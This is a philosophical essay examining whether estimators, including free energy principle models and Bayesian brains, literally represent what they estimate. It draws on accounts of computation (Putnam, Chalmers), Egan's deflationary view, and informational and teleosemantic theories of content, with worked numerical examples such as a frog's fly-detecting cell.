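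Ramstead and colleagues refer to Kiefer in a footnote, together with Horsman, Stepney and colleagues' *When does a physical system compute?* (2014), which offers a general account of when a physical process carries out a calculation. It requires a way of translating physical states into abstract ones, such that two routes lead to roughly the same result:

translation(physical outcome) ≈ calculation(translation(physical starting state))

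Suppose we pour four equal cups of water, at 22, 25, 21 and 24 degrees, into an insulated jug. The mixture will be at 23 degrees, the mean of the four numbers. We get the same result whether we translate the temperatures into numbers and then average them, or mix the water and then translate its temperature into a number. The consistency condition for Bayesian readings has the same form, with the interpretation map as the translation and Bayes' theorem in place of averaging.

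Horsman and colleagues think that a process that matches a calculation computes it only if someone or something uses the process to find the result, by encoding the numbers at the start and decoding the answer at the end. If the same four cups tip over into a sink, the mixed water still reaches the mean of their temperatures, but nothing computes that mean. On this account, the water in the bottle is not an estimator in its own right, because the observer is the only user in that example. A brain might contain parts that use each other's states in the required way, but showing this would require studying the brain.

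### Can a stone take an average?

Anyone who drops the user and keeps only the matching faces a well-known problem. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states. For example, suppose a program takes the four thermometer readings one at a time and reports the mean so far, giving 22, 23.5, 22.67 and 23. Over the same period, a stone warming in the sun passes through four different physical states. If we translate the first state as 22, the second as 23.5, and so on, the stone has calculated the mean of the readings.

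John Searle drew a similar conclusion in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He argued that the wall behind his desk contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matches the structure of a word processor, so whether something computes must depend on how an observer interprets it. If he is right, asking whether a brain is literally an estimator is pointless, because everything counts as one, but only relative to an interpreter.

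David Chalmers replies in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that implementing a program also depends on what the system would have done in other circumstances. If the third reading had been 29 instead of 21, the program would have reported 25.33, but the stone would have been in the same state, which we had translated as 22.67. The stone matches the program only on the one run we used to build the translation.

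The bottle does much better than the stone on this test. If the air had been colder, the water would have been colder too, and the observer's rule would have given a lower estimate. Because of this covariation, which premise 1 describes, critics should not dismiss estimator models as arbitrary in the way Putnam described.

But Chalmers found that the counterfactual test is still too easy to pass. A device that only prints each reading on a paper strip would pass it. Every series of readings produces a different strip, so we can translate each strip as the mean of the numbers printed on it. If the third reading had been 29, the strip would have been different, and its translation would have been 25.33. The device satisfies every such conditional but never averages anything. If we translated the strips differently, it would pass the same test for calculating the highest reading or the median.

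Chalmers therefore adds that each component of the abstract machine's state must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and that these parts must have the right causal relations to each other. A device that calculates the mean in the usual way would need one part that holds the running total and another that holds the number of readings. After four readings, these parts should hold 92 and 4, and changing only the count should change the answer predictably. The paper strip doesn't meet this requirement because it has no separate parts for the total and the count.

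The same requirement gives a fairly demanding sense in which a system could literally be a Bayesian estimator. It would have separate states for its prior and for the incoming evidence, and would combine them as Bayes' theorem requires. In the thermometer example, the prior had a mean of 20 and a variance of 4, and the posterior mean was 22.4. If we changed the prior mean to 24 inside a device that worked this way, its estimate should rise to 23.2. If we instead kept the prior mean at 20 and reduced the prior variance to 1, the estimate should fall to 21.5.

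The bottle fails this test because its "prior" is only a fact about the local weather. If we move the bottle to a warmer climate, an observer may need a new rule for estimating the air temperature from the glass temperature, but the water will respond to the glass as before. Brains could well pass the test, and some experiments bear on this. An animal with an innate prior that nothing can alter would be harder to judge, because we could not vary the prior to see whether the animal uses it.

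So premise 3 is false in general, but it may be true of particular systems, depending on how they work inside. Even for those systems, premise 4 would still need to be established. Chalmers defines implementation in purely causal terms, without mentioning content. Suppose a device holds 92, the sum of 22, 25, 21 and 24, in one part and 4 in another, and divides the first by the second. It would go through the same steps whether the four numbers were readings of a room's temperature or the ages of four students. Its workings therefore determine which calculation it performs, but not whether the answer is about the room's temperature.

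## Deflationary accounts of content

Premise 4, that an estimator represents what it estimates, would be much easier to defend if representing something required very little. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston call their notion of representation deflated, and in 2020 Ramstead and colleagues had already tried to build on the work of the philosopher Frances Egan. Egan's is the best-developed deflationary account of mental representation, but it supports premise 4 less than one might expect.

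Egan, in a *precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, her 2025 book, makes three claims:

- Calling a mental state a representation does not presuppose any special, substantive relation between the state and what it is about.
- Content is not essential to a mental state. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
- People always attribute content for practical reasons, to describe features of the mind that are not themselves about anything.

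Egan accepts that the firing of a cell in the visual cortex is real, but denies that any relation between the firing and an edge is enough to make the firing mean "edge".

### What an edge detector computes

*How to think about mental content* (Egan 2013) explains the view with a filter from David Marr's 1982 theory of vision. The filter takes in the light intensity at each point of the retinal image. It blurs the image slightly, to remove specks of noise, by replacing each intensity with an average of those around it, weighted by a bell curve. It then calculates how sharply the slope of the intensity changes at each point. Mathematicians call the whole operation the Laplacian of a Gaussian.

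A simplified version for a single row of points shows how this finds an edge. Suppose the brightness is 10 up to the fourth point and 50 from the fifth point on. We blur the row by taking half of each point's brightness and adding a quarter of each neighbour's. We then calculate the output at each point by adding its two neighbours' blurred values and subtracting twice its own blurred value.

| Point | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
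|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Blurred brightness | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Output | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

The output changes from positive to negative between points 4 and 5, where the brightness jumps. Marr's theory uses these "zero-crossings" to detect edges.

A brain contains no written numbers, so Egan needs two mappings to say that it computes this function. A realisation function groups the brain's physical states into vehicles, such as levels of activity in a population of nerve cells. An interpretation function then assigns each vehicle a number, which Egan calls its mathematical content. The brain computes the function if the states that stand for the inputs cause the state that stands for the correct output.

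Mathematical content does not depend on what the filter is for. If the same circuit sat in the auditory system and received signals from the ear, it would compute the same function. The mathematics alone therefore can't explain how an animal sees. The explanation also needs facts about the animal's normal surroundings, for example that zero-crossings that appear in the same place at several degrees of blur usually come from a physical boundary. Egan calls these facts the ecological component of the theory. In her view, the function, the algorithm, the vehicles and the ecological component together explain why the animal usually succeeds in seeing edges and occasionally fails.

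This explanation doesn't include the claim that the filter represents an edge. Egan calls "edge" a cognitive content and treats it as a gloss that theorists add to connect the mathematics to the ability they want to explain.

### Content as a gloss

A thought experiment in the 2013 paper illustrates how practical interests affect the gloss. On Earth, the states of a visual mechanism called Visua covary with edges. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an exact duplicate covary with shadows, and tracking shadows helps the creatures there find their way around. A theorist who wants to sell one textbook on both planets writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall, because readers need an appendix to work out what edgedows have to do with edges. "Edgedow" is as scientifically respectable as "edge",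 so the reason to prefer "edge" is that it suits readers on Earth.

The linguist Noam Chomsky goes further and holds that nothing like content is part of the theory of vision. Egan replies that we would then miss the theory's purpose. We wanted to know how animals see what is around them, and the gloss shows that a theory about Laplacians answers that question.

The notion of misrepresentation also comes from the gloss. In poor light, the filter may respond to a shadow as it normally responds to an edge. It still computes its usual function correctly. We say that it misrepresents the shadow as an edge because we expect it to help the animal see edges, and here it has not.

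This is awkward for premise 4. Suppose a device averages the four thermometer readings and gives 23 when the room is at 22 degrees. The device has made no mistake by the standard of mathematical content, because 23 is the mean of the readings. It would misrepresent the mean only if it malfunctioned and gave, say, 24. The room's temperature is neither an input to the function nor its output. So on Egan's account, the mathematical content of an estimator includes the data and the estimate but not the estimand, which appears only in the gloss.

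Premise 4 is also a claim about every estimator, whereas Egan offers no general theory of what makes something a representation. Instead, she holds that a scientific explanation of a cognitive ability posits representations when it identifies vehicles that play a causal role and assigns contents to them. She says this account has no implications for things like the Watt governor. She also thinks that Bayesian models in psychology typically do not yet posit representations, because they do not identify the internal states and processes that would carry out the inferences. Free energy models face a similar difficulty, because only the average internal state encodes the exact posterior, and a system that is never in that state can't use it as a vehicle.

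### Objections to the gloss

Egan's critics doubt that one can be a realist about vehicles and a pragmatist about their contents. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that neuroscientists need contents in order to find vehicles. Neuroscientists start with something like the onset of a cue, look for neural signals that correlate with it, and provisionally take one of those signals to represent the cue. They may later revise their view of what the vehicle is, deciding, for instance, that the timing of a cell's spikes matters more than their frequency. Mace and Roskies therefore think that Egan cannot leave content out of the theory, and expect her view to collapse into either pragmatism about vehicles as well or realism about content.

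Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that the cue's onset is an experimental variable, not a content. The relation between the signal and the cue is an essential part of the theory. The dispute is about whether such relations are enough to determine content or whether theorists' interests are also needed. Egan adds that a provisional content can help us discover a vehicle without being essential to it.

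This reply is mostly convincing. A doctor may find a tumour because the patient complained of pain, but the same tumour could have existed without pain. It is less clear what Egan should say if several ways of grouping the cells correlate with the cue equally well, because the choice of vehicle might then also depend on what we want to explain. Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, similarly suggests that computation and content may be more closely linked than Egan allows. However, defenders of premise 4 would gain little if her view failed. Pragmatism about vehicles would make it even more a matter of interpretation whether something represents, and realism about content would need a theory of what determines content.

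Michael Kirchhoff thinks that even the mathematical content is unreal. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, he points out that the Laplacian of a Gaussian applies to a continuous, noise-free image and involves a sum over an infinite domain, which no group of neurons could carry out. In the discussion that follows, Egan asks what more a system needs to compute a function than a causal organisation that we can interpret as computing it. She suspects that by Kirchhoff's standard a pocket calculator wouldn't really add. Kirchhoff insists that a system can be interpretable as computing something without actually computing it. But idealisation alone doesn't show that the brain computes nothing here. The filter in the table needs only a few points and simple arithmetic, and a real circuit could compute something close to it.

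In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) defends realism about content. One of Egan's main arguments is that scientific facts leave content indeterminate. The cells that guide a toad's hunting might represent flying food or moving, worm-shaped things, and she thinks the better choice depends on whether we are explaining how the cells evolved or how they work now. Orlandi replies that even if we can't say exactly what the cells represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that the content depends entirely on our interests. The mechanism and its environment make some contents much more plausible than others.

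Orlandi is right about this, but Egan could accept most of it, because the ecological component of her account already rules out many contents. They disagree about whether anything besides our interests can single out one of the remaining contents. Some philosophers hope that biological function can do this.

Orlandi also thinks Egan begs the question when she argues that content is inessential because the same kind of state could occur in another system with a different content. Even if a visual filter and an auditory filter compute the same function, they may not be in the same kind of state, because they have different jobs. Egan classifies states by the function they compute because, as she tells Mace and Roskies, theorists want theories that apply in every environment, including those where a particular gloss would be useless. That is a good reason to classify states this way, but it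 doesn't show that classifying them by their jobs is a mistake.

Orlandi's third objection is that mathematical content may not be content at all. This matters most for free energy theorists, who start from mathematical content. Egan compares assigning numbers to brain states with measuring, but a coin with a mass of seven grams is not about the number seven. Egan comes close to conceding the objection when she writes that there is "little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors".

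The *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) also objects to the comparison with measurement, on the grounds that 212 degrees Fahrenheit and 100 degrees Celsius are the same temperature, whereas a person's thought about water and a physically identical person's thought about a lookalike liquid on another planet concern different substances. This seems to miss Egan's point. She claims that the two descriptions of the thoughts pick out the same inner state in both thinkers, not that the liquids are the same.

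### From mathematical content to aboutness

Some philosophers accept mathematical content but want more from it. Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, an early response to Egan, welcomes the distinction between mathematical and cognitive content but rejects the idea that cognitive content is only a gloss. Ramstead and colleagues also want to keep "aboutness". They worry that Egan's version makes content so unimportant that it ends up close to the radical enactivism of Hutto and Myin. They think she underrates the ecological component, and that the free energy principle can replace the gloss with mathematics. Their version keeps the five parts of her theory:

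| Part of the theory | Edge filter | Free energy version |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Laplacian of a Gaussian | Variational free energy |
| Algorithm | Blur, then compare neighbouring points | Move down the slope of free energy |
| Vehicles | Activity of nerve cells | All the internal states of the organism |
| Processes | Causal steps from the retina to the output | Perceiving and acting in ways that reduce free energy |
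| Ecological component | Zero-crossings usually come from boundaries | Two geometries of the internal states |

Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020), in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, distinguish two information geometries, which measure how far apart probability distributions are. For two bell curves of the same width, for example, the distance is the gap between their means divided by their standard deviation. The intrinsic geometry measures distances between distributions of internal states, and the extrinsic geometry measures distances between the distributions over external states that the internal states encode.

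If the blanket state in the invented system rises from 1 to 2, the average internal state rises from 2 to 4. Its standard deviation is 1, so the intrinsic distance is 2. The mean of the bell curve encoded by the average internal state rises from 1 to 2. The standard deviation of this curve is about 0.71, so the extrinsic distance is 1/0.71, or about 1.41. If the external noise had a quarter of its variance, the extrinsic distance would double to 2.83 without any change inside the system.

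Ramstead and colleagues conclude that we can always associate a semantics with a system's physical states, and that this semantics comes from the system's own dynamics rather than from a scientist's interpretation. They think this answers the objection, made by many philosophers, that covariation is not enough for content.

It is hard to see how such a system represents what it estimates. A distribution over external states is "about" them in the statistician's sense that its variable stands for them. A bell curve with mean 1 and variance 0.5 would be the same mathematical object if its variable stood for a voltage. Defenders can reply that real correlations connect the internal states to particular external ones. However, Egan already includes such correlations in the ecological component and holds that they limit the possible contents without determining a single one. The water in the bottle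 covaries with the air temperature, but probably also with the number of people outside wearing coats, and we could construct an extrinsic geometry for either.

Replacing the ecological facts with geometry also loses some of their explanatory value. Zero-crossings usually come from boundaries, which helps to explain how computing the filter enables an animal to see. But a system can have both geometries without having any cognitive ability for them to explain. The bottle, for example, has both if it satisfies the principle's assumptions.

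Friston and colleagues write that the extrinsic geometry means only that one can map internal states to probability distributions, and that this does not show that the resulting descriptions refer to anything real. One could just as well say that a lectern believes the best way to persist is to do nothing. They distinguish between systems that only behave as if they computed with beliefs, systems we can explain better by describing them as computing, and systems we can also usefully describe as representing. They think a system counts as representing only once we ascribe content to its internal states.

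This caution is hard to reconcile with the view of Ramstead and colleagues, although Friston co-wrote both papers. If a system can have an extrinsic geometry while merely behaving as if it had beliefs, then the geometry cannot be what makes its internal states about anything.

Ramstead and colleagues concede that the external states in a generative model are guesses about the causes of sensory data, and that they need not correspond to anything in reality. These concessions further weaken premise 4, because if the supposed cause doesn't exist, there is no estimand and therefore no distance between the estimate and the truth.

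They also describe misrepresentation as an outstanding issue, and suggest that free energy might account for it because high free energy indicates that a hypothesis explains the sensory data badly. But in their appendix's equations the average internal state encodes the exact posterior, so free energy equals surprisal, which measures how improbable the blanket state is. Surprisal does not measure error, since a birdwatcher who correctly identifies a very rare bird is in an improbable state, while one who mistakes a good decoy for a common duck is having quite an ordinary experience.

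### Useful fictions

Ramstead and colleagues call their position a kind of "organism-centered fictionalism". Fictionalists about neural representation hold that talk of representations is useful but not literally true. Physicists similarly use the ideal gas model, in which molecules exert no forces on each other, without thinking any real gas is like that. The philosopher Mark Sprevak examined fictionalism about neural representation in 2013 without endorsing it. A fictionalist would say that premise 4 is literally false, even if it is helpful to talk as if estimators represented things.

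Egan doesn't call her own account fictionalist, because fictional objects can't cause anything and the representational vehicles in her account do. But she agrees with fictionalists that a theory can be useful even if the contents it assigns don't refer to an additional component of the brain.

Ramstead and colleagues' organism-centred fictionalism differs from both. They propose that the organism itself uses a set of hypotheses or categories, which they call its ontology, to interpret what it senses. This would explain why the representations matter to the organism and not only to the scientist. But using a hypothesis, in the ordinary sense, already involves representing something, so it can't explain how representation arises. If "using a hypothesis" means only that the organism's behaviour depends on its internal states, the proposal is just a causal and mathematical description, which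 Egan would accept without attributing any cognitive content.

### Deflated and naturalised at once

Deflating representation is in tension with naturalising it. If content is a gloss, as Egan thinks, then whether the water in the bottle represents the air depends partly on the purposes of whoever describes it. No theorem about the bottle could settle the matter, and it would not be mathematically necessary that estimators represent what they estimate. If representing a quantity instead consists in estimating it, then a definite relation between a state and a quantity makes the state a representation, regardless of anyone's purposes. Egan's first claim was that we don't need such a relation, and anyone who proposes one has to explain how it gives states determinate contents and allows for misrepresentation.

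The best reply is that the relation may be real but minimal. The water in the bottle covaries with the air whether or not anyone is interested, and one could define representing as standing in a statistical relation of this kind. The account would be naturalised because it uses only statistics, and deflated because it claims nothing beyond them. This position is consistent and is probably the most charitable reading of the footnote by Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston.

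A deflationary account that equates representation with covariation does not conflict with most critics, who accept the covariation and deny only that it makes an internal state about anything. Covariation is also still symmetric and does not determine what an internal state represents.

Defenders could answer that science needs nothing richer than the thin relation. Egan would partly agree, since she thinks a computational theory can explain seeing without cognitive content. She keeps the gloss because we describe seeing, before we have any theory of it, as something animals can get right or wrong. When an animal mistakes a shadow for an edge, its filter still covaries with the light and computes the right output. The thin relation is the same when the animal sees correctly, so it can't be what makes this case a mistake.

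## Naturalised theories of content and the problem of error

Premise 4 can explain mistakes only if representing something involves more than covarying with it. Philosophers have developed several naturalised accounts of what else it involves, and some start from the same statistics as the estimation claim.

### Dretske and the disjunction problem

The philosopher Fred Dretske published one of the best-known theories of this kind in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). According to Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Dretske held that a state R carries the information that S is the case if, given the background conditions,

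P(S | R) = 1, but P(S) < 1 without R

In other words, R makes certain something that was uncertain before. The painted thermometer fails this test, because seeing it at 20 degrees leaves us as uncertain about the room's temperature as we were before.

The mean of the four thermometer readings also fails Dretske's condition. It is typically off by about a degree, so an estimate of 23 does not make it certain that the room is at 23. Only an estimator that never errs could meet the condition, so it excludes most estimators, and the few that meet it can never misrepresent anything. Artiga and Sebastián think informational theories lost much of their support because states in nature hardly ever make anything certain and because the theory rules out error.

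Dretske tried to allow for error by appealing to a learning period. During learning, R occurs only when S is the case, and this gives R its content. Afterwards R can occur without S, and then it is wrong. But learners make mistakes too. A child learning to recognise dogs may mistake a sheep for one, and we would need a reason to exclude that occasion from those that give R its content. Dretske later combined correlation with function in *Explaining Behavior*. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that this combination also fails, though in a way that points towards a better theory.

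We can't solve the problem just by dropping the demand for certainty and letting a state represent whatever reliably causes it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a brain state that dogs normally cause but that a horse can also cause in poor light. If the state represents its causes, its content is "dog, or horse in poor light", so it is correct even when a horse causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The same problem arose for the edge cell.

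Philosophers usually discuss the problem with a frog. Some cells in a frog's visual system respond to small, dark, moving things, and the frog snaps at whatever sets them off. Suppose that 100 dark specks pass a frog in an afternoon, of which 90 are flies and 10 are pellets thrown by an experimenter. One of these cells fires at all of them. If we treat each firing as an estimate that something of a certain kind is present, the number of errors depends on the kind:

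| Estimand | Wrong estimates out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Whether there is a dark speck | 0 |
| Whether there is a fly | 10 |
| Whether there is a pellet | 90 |

The cell does the same thing in all three rows. The ten firings at pellets misrepresent something only if the cell's firing is about flies, and a theory of content has to establish that it is. An estimator's errors are defined by the choice of estimand, so they are no evidence that the estimator is about anything, even though having exactly defined errors was one reason estimates looked like representations.

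### Usher's statistical theory

The closest earlier relative of the estimation claim is a theory by the psychologist Marius Usher. In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), Usher proposed that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, which need not include the object that did cause it on a given occasion. In Artiga and Sebastián's summary, a state Rᵢ represents Sᵢ if two conditions hold for every other candidate Sⱼ and every other state Rⱼ:

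P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ)

P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ)

The first condition is that nothing else produces the state as reliably as Sᵢ does. The second is that no other state is as good a sign of Sᵢ. For example, an animal might have one group of cells that responds to dogs and another that responds to all mammals. Even if dogs excite the second group more than any other mammal does, that group does not represent dogs, because the first group is a better sign of them.

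This theory allows frequent error. Suppose an animal's alarm state occurs at every dangerous moment and at 10% of safe ones, and that 1% of moments are dangerous. Then 1,000 moments will include 10 true alarms and 99 false ones. The state still represents danger, because danger produces it more reliably than safety does and because danger is more likely when the state occurs than when it does not. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder’s SINBAD Neurosemantics*, discusses such animals, treats their mistakes as a normal result of categorising with a noisy brain, and says they require no malfunction.

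Usher's theory is a clear improvement on Dretske's, but it conflicts with premise 4. The room's temperature affects the estimate of 23 degrees only through the four readings. The estimate is certain to be 23 if the readings average 23, but it could easily be 22 or 24 if the room is at 23. Usher's conditions therefore imply that the estimate represents the mean of the readings, not the temperature of the room.

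The same thing happens with a Markov blanket, because the internal state cannot carry more information about the external state than about the blanket. In the invented system, the internal state shares about 1.16 bits of information with the blanket state and 0.55 bits with the external state. If a state represents whatever it depends on most, the internal state represents the blanket.

Artiga and Sebastián raise this objection in general form. One area of the brain responds selectively to faces, but its activity probably depends even more closely on earlier activity in the thalamus, a relay station for signals from the eye. It would then follow that the face area represents the thalamus. Chris Eliasmith, who holds a similar theory, says that a state cannot represent anything linked to it by a computation inside the system. Artiga and Sebastián reply that, on many views, we cannot say what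 a system computes until we know what its states represent. Besides, some brain states seem to represent other states of the brain or body.

Usher's theory also has trouble with the frog. Flies, pellets and specks in general all make the cell fire every time, so they tie on the first condition and the cell represents none of them. If a few flies were too pale to notice, the cell would respond more reliably to pellets than to flies, and pellets would be the better candidate for what it represents. Artiga and Sebastián describe a more natural case. Some predators avoid both honeybees and droneflies, which are harmless but look like bees. If honeybees evolved to look less like typical bees, the predators' internal state might respond more reliably to droneflies. It would then represent droneflies, and we could no longer explain why the predators avoid harmless prey.

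They add that a theory like this would let us change what an animal represents just by killing some bees. This does not follow from the first condition, which depends on how the predator responds to each kind of insect, not on how many there are. But they are right on their main point, which is that animals can have good reason to react to something that is not the most reliable cause of their reaction.

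The second condition creates a further conflict with premise 4. A brain may use one network to track a ball by sight and another to track it by sound at the same time. Under Usher's formula, only the better of the two networks can represent the ball's path, although both estimate it.

### A dilemma about error

Defenders of the estimation claim could avoid these results by stipulating that the estimand always lies beyond the blanket, but they would still have to say what determines the value each internal state stands for. Under the mathematics, this could only be the system's long-run statistics or a model supplied by an observer, and neither gives a satisfactory account of error.

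The synchronisation map uses long-run statistics. An individual internal state can be wrong, but the average internal state cannot be systematically wrong, because the map assigns it whatever average external state actually occurs.

This means that some ordinary mistakes no longer count as mistakes. If a thermometer always shows two degrees too many, a display of 25 goes with a room at 23 over the long run, so on the map "25" would mean 23 degrees. The thermometer would then be accurate, but its numerals would be unusual. If we took our statistics from someone wearing prism glasses, the visual state that used to go with a cup on the left would now mean that the cup is on the right. Their visual system would be correct about the cup while their hand reached to the wrong side of it.

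One could determine the content using only statistics from before the person put on the glasses. Isaac (2018), who also bases content on statistical correlations, suggests that misrepresentation might arise from violations of ergodicity, roughly the assumption that a single long run of a system has the same statistics as all its possible runs together. Relying on the earlier period gives the right answer for the glasses, but the correlations while the person wears them are just as real, and the statistics alone do not determine which period should count.

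The other possibility is that an observer's model determines what the system represents. Error is then easy to find, but relative to the model. An observer who reads the frog's cell as estimating flies will count ten mistakes, while one who reads it as estimating specks will count none. Similarly, a single state of the counting machine can be nearly right on one of its two readings and badly wrong on the other.

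Baker and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. People often see a face in an electrical outlet. Suppose that the outlet produces the same activity in the face area as a real face does. If representing is only carrying information, this activity represents "face or outlet" and is correct, but if we assume that the area's task is to identify other people, the activity is a mistake. Whether there is an error therefore depends on the task, so we need to know where the task comes from. If the researchers supply it, we return to Egan's view that content is a gloss.

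A bolder response is to deny that misrepresentation occurs. *Conceptual Flux* argues that no naturalistic theory of content leaves room for it, and that what we call correcting an error is replacing one concept with a more useful one. Defenders of the estimation claim could adopt this view, but they could then no longer treat a wrong estimate as a state that gets the world wrong, and the possibility of getting the world wrong was part of what we meant by a representation.

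### Maps that guide action

Another approach looks for content in the structure of a whole model. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, defends it for predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the error in its predictions. William Ramsey had demanded that anything we call a representation should do the job of one. Gładziejewski's example of something that does this job is a map, which has four relevant features:

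- Its structure resembles the structure of the terrain, and its usefulness depends on that resemblance.
- It guides what its user does.
- It can do so when the terrain is out of sight.
- Its user can discover that it is wrong, for example by following it into a dead end.

Gładziejewski thinks the brain's generative models have all four features, and that having all four matters. A key has to match its lock to work, but nobody thinks a key represents a lock.

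A bare estimator usually has only part of the first feature. The water in the bottle is warmer when the air is warmer, so the states of the water preserve the order of the air temperatures. But the bottle does not use the temperature of its water for anything. It cannot use it to predict tomorrow's air temperature, and it cannot detect errors in its estimate of the current one.

Kiefer and Hohwy (2017), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, go further and measure misrepresentation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the brain's recognition model and the posterior that its generative model implies. Suppose someone hears barking and is 90% confident that the neighbour's dog is out for a walk and 10% confident that it is in its pen. Their generative model, properly applied to the same sounds, would give 20% and 80%. The divergence is about 1.15 (using natural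 logarithms), so the guess counts as a misrepresentation.

The measure detects a conflict between two of the person's models. If the dog is out for a walk, revising the guess to 20% and 80% would reduce the divergence to zero but move the guess further from the truth. Kiefer and Hohwy recognise this. They call the measure internal and add an external one, which compares the generative model with the actual causes of the person's sensations. They expect the two measures to agree over time because sensory input from the world corrects the model.

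This is plausible for a brain that keeps learning. It is less useful to defenders of the estimation claim, because in their theory the internal measure is zero by definition at the average internal state. We can use the external measure to detect real errors, but only once we know which causes the model's hypotheses are about. Kiefer and Hohwy think the structure of the whole model determines which causes these are.

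Kiefer and Hohwy's treatment of disjunctive contents doesn't quite solve the frog case. A model that uses one hypothesis for both dogs and sheep may explain a blurry glimpse as well as a finer model would. But it will predict worse in the long run, because dogs and sheep behave differently, so they count the lumping as a kind of error. By that standard, a frog that lumps flies and pellets together makes the same error with both, whereas we wanted to say that it is right about the flies and wrong about the pellets.

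### What the signal is for

The frog gets nourishment from the flies but not from the pellets. Teleosemantic theories use differences like this to determine content. They appeal to the function of a state or of the mechanisms around it. That function is usually what natural selection or learning favoured the state or mechanisms for doing.

Ruth Millikan developed the most influential version, in which a sender produces a signal, a receiver acts on it, and the two cooperate in carrying out their functions. The signal represents whatever has to be the case for the receiver's action to succeed in the way that explains why such receivers exist. In the chapter *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau illustrates this with monkeys that climb trees when they hear a leopard alarm but look up when they hear an eagle alarm. Looking up helps them survive if there is an eagle, so the eagle alarm is true when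 there is an eagle and false when there isn't.

For the frog, the cell's firing is the signal and the mechanism that controls the tongue is the receiver. Snapping helps the frog only if there is food in front of it, so the ten firings at pellets are errors. They would still be errors if 90 of the 100 specks were pellets, because it does not matter how often the condition for success is met. The theory also explains why the firing represents something in the world and not an earlier stage of the frog's vision, because a pattern of light on the retina does not feed the frog.

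A bare estimator fails Millikan's test. The rule for the bottle gives an estimate of the air temperature, but nothing in the bottle acts on the estimate, and the water has no history of selection for tracking the air. Learning can supply the right kind of history. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle*, mention a rat that presses a lever because pressing it has brought food before. The rat's earlier presses play the part that ancestors play in evolution.

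Function might not make content as determinate as we would like. Usher argues that if the frog's cell represents flies because flies helped the frog's ancestors survive, we should instead say that it represents nutrients, since the nutrients are what helped. By similar reasoning, a male hoverfly that chases an infertile female would be misrepresenting her. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner finds that theories that rely on an animal's past face a persistent tension between giving states determinate contents and allowing those states to be wrong, and proposes a forward-looking theory instead.

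These are fair objections, but they do not affect every case equally. "Fly" and "food" are both reasonable answers for the frog, and responding to the pellets is an error on either answer, whereas the estimation claim left open whether there were any errors at all.

Usher also cites an experiment in which monkeys learned to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The researchers later changed the task so that the monkeys had to sort the pictured animals by leg length. Some cells in the front of the monkeys' brains that had responded to cats began to respond to long-legged animals. Usher thinks a historical theory should say that these cells still represent cats, because they mostly responded to cats in the past. But a defender of a functional theory can count the later training as a new history, like the rat's, in which responding to long legs brought the reward.

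Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) relaxes the historical requirement. It starts from task functions, which are outcomes that a system achieves robustly across circumstances and that evolution, learning or the system's own persistence has stabilised. Deliberate design can also provide task functions. The system achieves these outcomes by exploiting correlations or structural correspondences between its internal states and the world, and a state's content depends on which of these relations directly explains the system's success. The firing of the frog's cell correlates with both specks and food, but the correlation with specks helps the frog to eat only because most specks are food.

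On this account, a bare estimator has only half of what it needs to represent something. The output of the device that averages four thermometer readings correlates with the room's temperature, and a system could exploit that correlation, but nothing does yet. If someone connects the device to a heater and uses it to keep the room at 21 degrees, the correlation begins to explain how the system succeeds. The estimate can then represent the temperature, even though the averaging rule has not changed.

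Shea's approach also gives a reasonable answer to a standard objection to historical theories. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact physical copy of a living person. This "Swampman" has no history, so it seems none of its states could mean anything. Landau and Keren explain that Shea accepts this conclusion for the first moment, but thinks Swampman's states begin to acquire content once it interacts with its surroundings and learns from success and failure.

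These ideas are compatible with structural representation. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann, 2024) suggests that the brain's models get their content from their structure, and that the signals passing between them, such as predictions and prediction errors, get theirs from their functions. Both parts of this proposal depend on facts about how the brain uses its states.

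### Does minimising free energy supply a function?

Free energy theorists might reply that the systems they model as estimators may already have functions, because these systems persist by acting on their surroundings. Mann and Pain defend this view, arguing that any system that meets the conditions of the free energy principle has a proper function in Millikan's sense.

The argument treats earlier stages of a system as the ancestors of later ones. Suppose a bacterium returns to a state it was in yesterday. Yesterday's stage helps explain today's, because the bacterium's actions kept it within the range of states in which it can survive. Those actions therefore have the function of keeping it there. Sensory states are the sender, internal states are the signal, and active states are the receiver. If an internal state makes the bacterium swim south, and swimming south helps only when there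 is a toxin to the north, the internal state represents a toxin to the north.

This is the most promising defence of the estimation claim, because it explains how an internal state could be wrong. If there is no toxin, the state misrepresents the water around the bacterium, even if false alarms are common. Long-run statistics therefore no longer guarantee that the state is correct.

The weak point in Mann and Pain's argument is that it stretches Millikan's notion of function almost too far, as they and a reviewer agree. Her theory explains how things are copied, whereas theirs concerns a single thing that lasts. If necessary, they would accept the conditional conclusion that free energy systems have functions if merely persisting things can have them. Shea allows for functions of roughly this kind, so the condition may well be met.

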